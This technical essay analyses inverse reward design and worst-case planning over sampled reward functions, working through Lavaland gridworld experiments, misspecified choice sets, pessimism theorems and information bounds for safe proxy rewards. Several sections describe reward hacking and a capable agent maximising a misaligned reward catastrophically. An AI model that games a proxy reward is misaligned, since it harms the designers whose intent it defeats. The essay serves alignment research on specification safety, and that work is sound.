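A builder who checks the assumed options and features may still miss some mistakes. Cautious planning is another defence. Instead of acting on its best guess, the agent draws several reward functions from its posterior and chooses the plan with the best worst-case score across them. An error in the model may then do no harm, provided that at least one of the sampled reward functions penalises the harmful plan.

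No theorem guarantees that a cautious robot will avoid harm. The evidence that it does comes from experiments in a small gridworld. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove only one proposition about inverse reward design (IRD), and it concerns the inference rather than the planning. It shows that adding the same vector φ₀ to the feature counts of every trajectory in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged, because the factor exp(β w·φ₀) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

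### Planning for the worst sampled reward

An agent that maximises its average reward over the posterior ignores its uncertainty. Averaging w·φ over the samples gives the same result as averaging the weights first, so the agent acts as if the average weights were the true ones. If half the samples penalise lava and half reward it by the same amount, lava's average weight is zero and Rob drives through it.

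In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent knows the reward of every tile in a small grid almost exactly, except for one tile with a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. An agent that maximises average reward cuts through the unknown tile, because that route has a value of 8.0 and going round has a value of 5.2. If the agent instead maximises the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of cutting through falls to 2.7 and the agent goes round.

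Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use sampled weights wᵢ and choose the trajectory

ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

This takes the worst case once for the whole trajectory. They also tried a version that takes it separately at each state sₜ:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ).

Suppose the agent has two samples. One gives lava −10 and ice +10, and the other gives lava +10 and ice −10. A path over one cell of each earns 0 under both samples, so the first formula scores it as harmless. The second formula scores it −20, because the minimum can come from a different sample at each step. In an informal comparison, the second formula was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because, for each type of terrain, it needs only one sample that gets that type right, whereas the first formula needs a single sample that gets every type right.

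Both formulas need a reference point. Suppose path A earns −2 and path B −4 under one sample, while A earns −6 and B −3 under another. The worst cases are −6 for A and −4 for B, so the agent takes B. If we add 5 to every reward in the second sample, each sample still ranks the paths as before, but the worst cases are now −2 for A and −4 for B, so the agent takes A. Choosing a different zero for a feature adds a constant like this. As the proposition shows, the constant doesn't affect the posterior, but it can change the cautious plan.

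Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways to set the zero point of each sampled reward function. If the initial state scores zero under every sample, a robot that knows little about the reward tends to stay where it is. If the feature counts from training score zero, the robot tries to reproduce the features it would have encountered in training. The third method subtracts a normalising constant for each sample, which corrects for how much reward that sample makes available overall. Using the feature counts from training worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

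Methods for language models have the same difficulty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the worst case over an ensemble of models trained on human preferences. It first measures each model's rewards against a reference policy and subtracts an average over answers in the data, so the rewards have a common zero.

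### What the Lavaland experiments measured

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cautious planning in Lavaland, a gridworld based on the story of Alice and Rob. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that followed the proxy reward literally with two cautious IRD robots, one for each approximation of the denominator, in four conditions.

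| Condition | What the robot could measure | Why lava was a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | The proxy's weight on lava had made no difference in training |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target | Lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell | The proxy, fitted to 1,000 examples of the other terrains, gave lava an arbitrary value |
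| Classifier features | 50 numbers per cell, which a classifier sorted into grass, dirt or target for the proxy | The classifier could label lava as the target |

In the first two conditions, the researchers drew the proxy at random. In the others, they aimed for a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava and published the results as a bar chart without printed values. The cautious robots touched lava less often than the literal one in the conditions with indicators, and the result with raw observations was essentially the same. With classifier features, every method did much worse. The chart's scale goes up to 80% of runs for the last two conditions and 40% for the first two.

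*Inverse Reward Design* gives separate reasons for the weak result with classifier features. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target. The IRD robots had to use a reward linear in the raw numbers to explain behaviour planned on classified terrain, so they had to both find a linear reward that fitted the behaviour and work out how uncertain it was.

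These experiments support caution towards terrain the designer never considered. They provide little evidence about whether caution still protects when the model is wrong, because the robot knew the real training map and its observations could distinguish lava from other terrain. The experiments also measured only whether the robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

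### Why a wrong choice set teaches nothing about lava

The protection in Lavaland doesn't depend on knowing which reward functions Alice could have written. Suppose that lava has the same feature count, k, under every option in the assumed choice set. Let w_L be the weight on lava, and v(c) the reward that option c earns from everything else. Then

P(c | w) = exp(β(w_L k + v(c))) / Σ exp(β(w_L k + v(c′))) = exp(β v(c)) / Σ exp(β v(c′)).

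In a training environment without lava, k is zero for every reward function Alice could have written and for every one the agent wrongly believes she could have written. The lava term therefore cancels, and if the prior treats w_L as independent of the other weights, the posterior for w_L equals the prior. Under that prior, invented options, missing options, duplicates and a wrong β can all distort v(c), but they don't change the posterior for w_L.

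The same cancellation explains how the robot with two sensors avoided the trap. In training, both sensors always gave the same reading, so only the sum of their weights for each terrain affected its behaviour, and the data couldn't determine how to divide that sum between them. On lava the readings differed, so the reward for lava varied across the samples, and the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

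The agent misread Alice's choice of 5 grass cells as a liking for grass because it assumed she could have had 1, 3 or 5. This didn't change its prior for the lava weight. If that prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the worst of 50 samples gives a lava cell a reward of about −2.2 on average. The agent therefore won't cross a lava cell to save 2 steps if each step has a reward of −1.

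The agent can still behave badly around lava. If it is sure that each grass cell adds 1, it will cross a lava cell to reach 3 extra grass cells, because the gain of 3 exceeds the 2.2 it subtracts for the lava. The wrong choice set didn't change the agent's belief about lava, but it led the agent to believe falsely that the grass was worth the risk.

### When the robot can't tell lava from dirt

The cancellation leaves the lava weight uncertain, but the weight has an effect only if some feature distinguishes lava. If Rob's features have the same values for lava as for dirt, every sampled reward gives the two the same score, regardless of the number of samples or the width of the prior.

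Cautious planning also protects less as lava and dirt become more alike. Suppose lava differs from dirt by 0.1 in one feature that never varied in training. With 50 samples from a standard normal prior, the worst-case penalty is about 0.22, so Rob will cross the lava to save a single step.

A missing feature that did vary in training is worse, because data then remove the protection that uncertainty provided. No feature records who owns the grass in Alice's two gardens. After one pair of choices, the posterior for the grass penalty is wide, and the highest penalty among 50 samples is typically about 8 steps, so the cautious agent walks around the grass in both gardens. It loses 2 steps' worth of reward by avoiding Alice's own lawn, but it also stays off the neighbour's.

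As contradictory pairs accumulate, the posterior narrows around a penalty of 4. The cautious agent stays off the neighbour's grass only if at least one of its 50 samples is above 5. After about 13 pairs, the highest sample is typically no more than 5, and after a hundred pairs it is about 4.4. The cautious agent then drives over the neighbour's lawn and avoids Alice's, just as the agent without caution does.

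### When the recorded training environment is wrong

The agent has to know which environment Alice had in mind. A project may store 20 maps, but she may have watched Rob on only 5, or someone may have updated the simulator after she finished.

Suppose the recorded map has a lava cell on Rob's path, and going round it takes 3 more steps. Alice's proxy ignores lava, so when the agent simulates the proxy on this map, Rob drives through the cell. The agent assumes Alice approved of this. Suppose it initially considers two hypotheses equally likely, that lava is harmless and that a lava cell is as bad as 100 steps. With β = 1 and a detouring proxy among her assumed options, the probability that Alice would choose her proxy is 0.95 if lava is harmless. It is about exp(−97), or 1 in 10⁴², if lava is as bad as 100 steps. No practical number of posterior samples will include the hypothesis that would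 keep Rob out of the lava.

Lava elsewhere on the recorded map may do no harm. If none of the assumed reward functions sends Rob through it, its feature count is zero for every option and its weight still cancels. Under the approximation that sums over all trajectories, the weight no longer cancels, because some trajectories visit the lava. The agent then takes Alice's proxy as a rejection of those trajectories and lowers its estimate of lava's value. That is the right change for lava, but the agent would have learned to avoid gold in the same way if the cell had contained gold.

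### When one scale ties the weights together

The posterior for lava's weight equals the prior only if the prior treats the weights as independent. Bobu and colleagues scale the weights to unit norm for their test of fit. This makes the weights dependent, because a large weight on grass leaves little for lava.

Suppose an agent has weights for steps, grass and lava, and initially considers all combinations of unit norm equally likely. The typical size of each weight (its root mean square) is 0.58. Alice then picks a route with 5 grass cells a hundred times, and each time the agent wrongly believes that she could have taken one with 1 or 3. At β = 1, its average weight on grass rises to 0.97, in favour of grass, and the typical size of the lava weight falls to 0.17, even though none of the choices involved lava.

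When the grass weight is 0.97, no sampled lava weight can be lower than −0.24, so the agent will cross a lava cell for one extra cell of grass. If the lava weight had instead had an independent normal prior with standard deviation 0.58, the lowest of 50 samples would have been about −1.3, and the agent would not have crossed, even with the same false belief about grass. A builder can avoid this problem by fixing the scale with one well-understood weight, such as −1 per step, and giving the other weights independent priors.

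### When the protective hypothesis has almost disappeared

Grass was present in training, so its weight doesn't cancel, and a wrong choice set can reverse which rewards the posterior favours. Cautious planning can sometimes still protect against this error, because a worst-case planner ignores how probable each sampled reward is. A single sample that penalises grass is enough to keep Rob off it.

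Suppose again that Alice picks 5 grass cells and the agent assumes her options were 1, 3 or 5. With equal priors, the odds of "fewer is better" against "more is better" after n such choices are exp(−4βn).

| β | Times Alice picks 5 cells | Probability of "fewer is better" | Chance that 50 samples include it | Chance that 1,000 samples include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8% | 60% | Over 99.9% |
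| 1 | 2 | 0.034% | 1.7% | 28% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 0.6% |

After one choice at β = 1, an agent that assigns 98% probability to the wrong answer can still behave well. At β = 3, the protective hypothesis has a probability of about 6 in a million, and the agent needs roughly half a million samples for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. So caution helps against a mild error in the assumed options, but fails when the agent has more evidence or trusts the designer more.

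### What caution costs when there are many features

Because the sampled rewards disagree about anything unfamiliar, a cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

The worst-case penalty for entering a new cell grows with the number of features that didn't vary in training. Suppose each of these features has a value of 1 in the new cell and an independent standard normal weight. With one such feature, the worst of 50 samples gives the cell a penalty of about 2.2. With four, the sum of the weights has a standard deviation of 2, so the penalty doubles to about 4.5.

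| Unseen features in the cell | Worst case, 50 samples | Worst case, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | −3.2 |
| 4 | −4.5 | −6.5 |
| 25 | −11.2 | −16.2 |

A new path that saves 4 steps is therefore acceptable if one unseen feature describes it, but not if four do, even though the four features may just describe the same terrain in more detail. If the agent meets the four features on four separate steps and takes the worst case at each step, the total penalty with 50 samples is 9.0. Under a normal prior, the worst case grows without limit as samples are added, so a builder who draws more samples to estimate the posterior better also makes the agent more cautious.

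Other forms of caution can be more expensive still. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a general formula for pessimistic rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the posterior for an answer's reward is normal, with mean μ and variance σ², the pessimistic reward is

μ − σ²/(2τ),

where τ sets how strongly training holds the model close to its starting point. (The paper writes β for τ, which has nothing to do with a designer's rationality.) The penalty depends on the variance, so it grows in proportion to the number of independent unseen features. If one costs 2.2, four cost about 9.

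Following the advice to include a feature when in doubt can make a cautious planner too cautious, because every feature that never varied in training makes new places look more dangerous. A designer who adds features to help the planner detect lava should therefore also provide training environments in which the harmless features vary.

### What recent theorems about pessimism assume

Several proven guarantees for pessimistic agents depend on conditions that a misspecified model can violate.

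*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a system that generates N answers and returns the one that scores highest on learned reward minus a penalty for unfamiliarity. Its main theorem assumes that the learned reward is wrong only in directions that don't affect the true reward. The lava case resembles this, because the agent's learned reward may be right for everything it saw in training and arbitrary elsewhere. A reversed weight on grass violates the assumption, and there is no reason to expect a large penalty because grass is familiar terrain.

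In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), an agent explores safely even when it must learn both the rewards and the costs. This safety guarantee requires a calibrated model, one whose stated margins of error contain the true values. The garden agent's narrow posterior around a grass cost of 4 isn't calibrated, because the true costs are 1 and 9.

Pessimism can also fail when the hypothesis space contains the truth. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a case where an agent must choose between two answers and scores each by the lowest reward that any remaining hypothesis allows. Both answers score 0, so the agent has no way to pick the good one. In another of the paper's examples, a pessimistic agent does find a good answer once it can examine a large enough pool of candidates. The usefulness of pessimism therefore depends on the agent's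 hypotheses and the choices available to it.

### How much a designer would have to convey

Even if the agent interprets the proxy correctly, the proxy may contain too little information about what the designer wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a very capable agent needs an enormous amount of information to be safe.

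Marklund and colleagues model a designer who gives an agent a fixed proxy reward function over outcomes, where an outcome is a whole course of events. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The first baseline for comparison is an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's goal. It achieves little but is mostly harmless, like a robot with random settings that falls over and lies there. The second is a highly capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's goal. It may do far worse, because it rearranges the world to suit that reward. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels.

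Their main theorem is a lower bound on I, the number of bits of information that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V‖q).

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, V is the safety threshold, and q measures how well an agent does when it maximises an unrelated reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and q. If V is 0.5 and q is 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

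That is about 290 kilobytes, which is small for a data set of human preferences but large for a handwritten reward function. Even if Alice chose among a million proxies that all produce different behaviour, her choice would convey at most 20 bits. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of alternatives. These figures are illustrations of the theorem, not measurements, and the size of the bound depends entirely on them.

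The theorem also makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the true reward of each outcome is an independent draw, so the agent learns nothing about similar outcomes from finding that one is bad. The second is that the agent can infer nothing about what the designer wants from the range of outcomes it could bring about. A second theorem relaxes the first assumption by letting outcomes within a known group share a reward, although different groups remain independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help the coding agent much, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

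The bound still applies to a cautious agent that scores each outcome by its worst sampled reward and fixes those scores before it learns about its environment, because the scores are another fixed reward function made from the same information. The theorem does not cover a robot that measures rewards against its current situation, because its reward function depends on the environment. The independence assumptions also rule out the main reason for treating the current situation as safe, which is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

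One of the paper's lemmas supports the idea behind IRD by showing that an agent does at least as well in expectation when it maximises the average true reward given the proxy as when it maximises the proxy itself. Like the main theorem, the lemma assumes that what the agent can achieve reveals nothing about the designer's goal. It also requires the correct average, which an agent with a wrong choice set or a missing feature doesn't have. In the two gardens, the agent that literally followed Alice's functions did better than the one that inferred a single penalty for grass.

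Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. No matter how few bits the proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy optimised to some level does better than an uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good. The proof shows only that such a level exists, so a builder would still have to find it without knowing the true reward.

### Wider priors, limits on β and questions to the designer

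Doubling the standard deviation of the prior doubles both the worst case for lava and the penalty on gold. It doesn't help with lava that looks like dirt. Widening the prior also isn't enough to fix the reversed preference about grass at β = 3. The agent would have to start with odds of about 8,600 to 1 in favour of "fewer is better" to end with a 5% probability on it, so the builder would have to be nearly certain of the answer beforehand.

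The builder could also draw some of the samples from the prior instead of the posterior. If half the prior's probability is on rewards that penalise grass, at least one of five such samples would penalise it 97% of the time. But a worst-case planner gives each sample the same influence, so the agent would be almost as wary of grass as if it had learned nothing from Alice.

A minimum value for β makes matters worse. In the two gardens, the best-fitting β is 0, and an agent that infers β together with the weights gradually returns to its prior over the cost of grass, so it stays uncertain enough to be cautious. If the builder doesn't let β fall below 1, the agent has to treat both choices as evidence about the cost and settles on 4.

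A fixed limit on β helps only for a limited number of choices. In the example with 1, 3 or 5 grass cells, the probability of the protective hypothesis stays at or above 1% only if β times the number of choices is no more than about 1.15, so the limit must keep falling as the agent sees more choices. Under the same limit, an agent with the correct options would never become more than 76% sure that Alice prefers fewer grass cells. The builder would give up most of the benefit of inference to guard against a mistake the agent may not have made.

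Asking the designer can reduce needless detours without giving up the protection of caution. When the samples differ on a new terrain, Rob can stop and ask Alice instead of always going round, and she can tell it that gold is welcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be essential. Mindermann and colleagues tested agents that planned for the average reward, so their simulations don't show how much questions help a cautious planner.

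Feedback can also correct a reward that starts out too pessimistic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested this in a gridworld where the agent should visit nine cells with tomatoes, using a proxy reward that wrongly penalised three of those cells. The method was designed for proxies that are too generous, but it was still effective with this one. In a traffic task, a single round of preferences repaired a proxy that left out the reward for vehicle speed.

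An agent that asks only when its samples disagree fails in the same cases as a cautious planner. When all its samples agree that the lava is dirt, that Alice approved of driving through it, or that she likes grass, it doesn't ask. Something outside the posterior has to trigger the question. A detector that works on raw camera images could flag lava as unlike anything in training, even when the reward features don't distinguish it from dirt. It wouldn't detect a reversed preference about grass, because grass is familiar. To catch that error, the builder can show Alice Rob's plans before it acts, including those it is confident about.

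The agent can follow the proxy Alice wrote for an environment if she has already watched Rob there and approved of the result. It needs to use the inferred reward, and be cautious about it, only in environments she hasn't checked.
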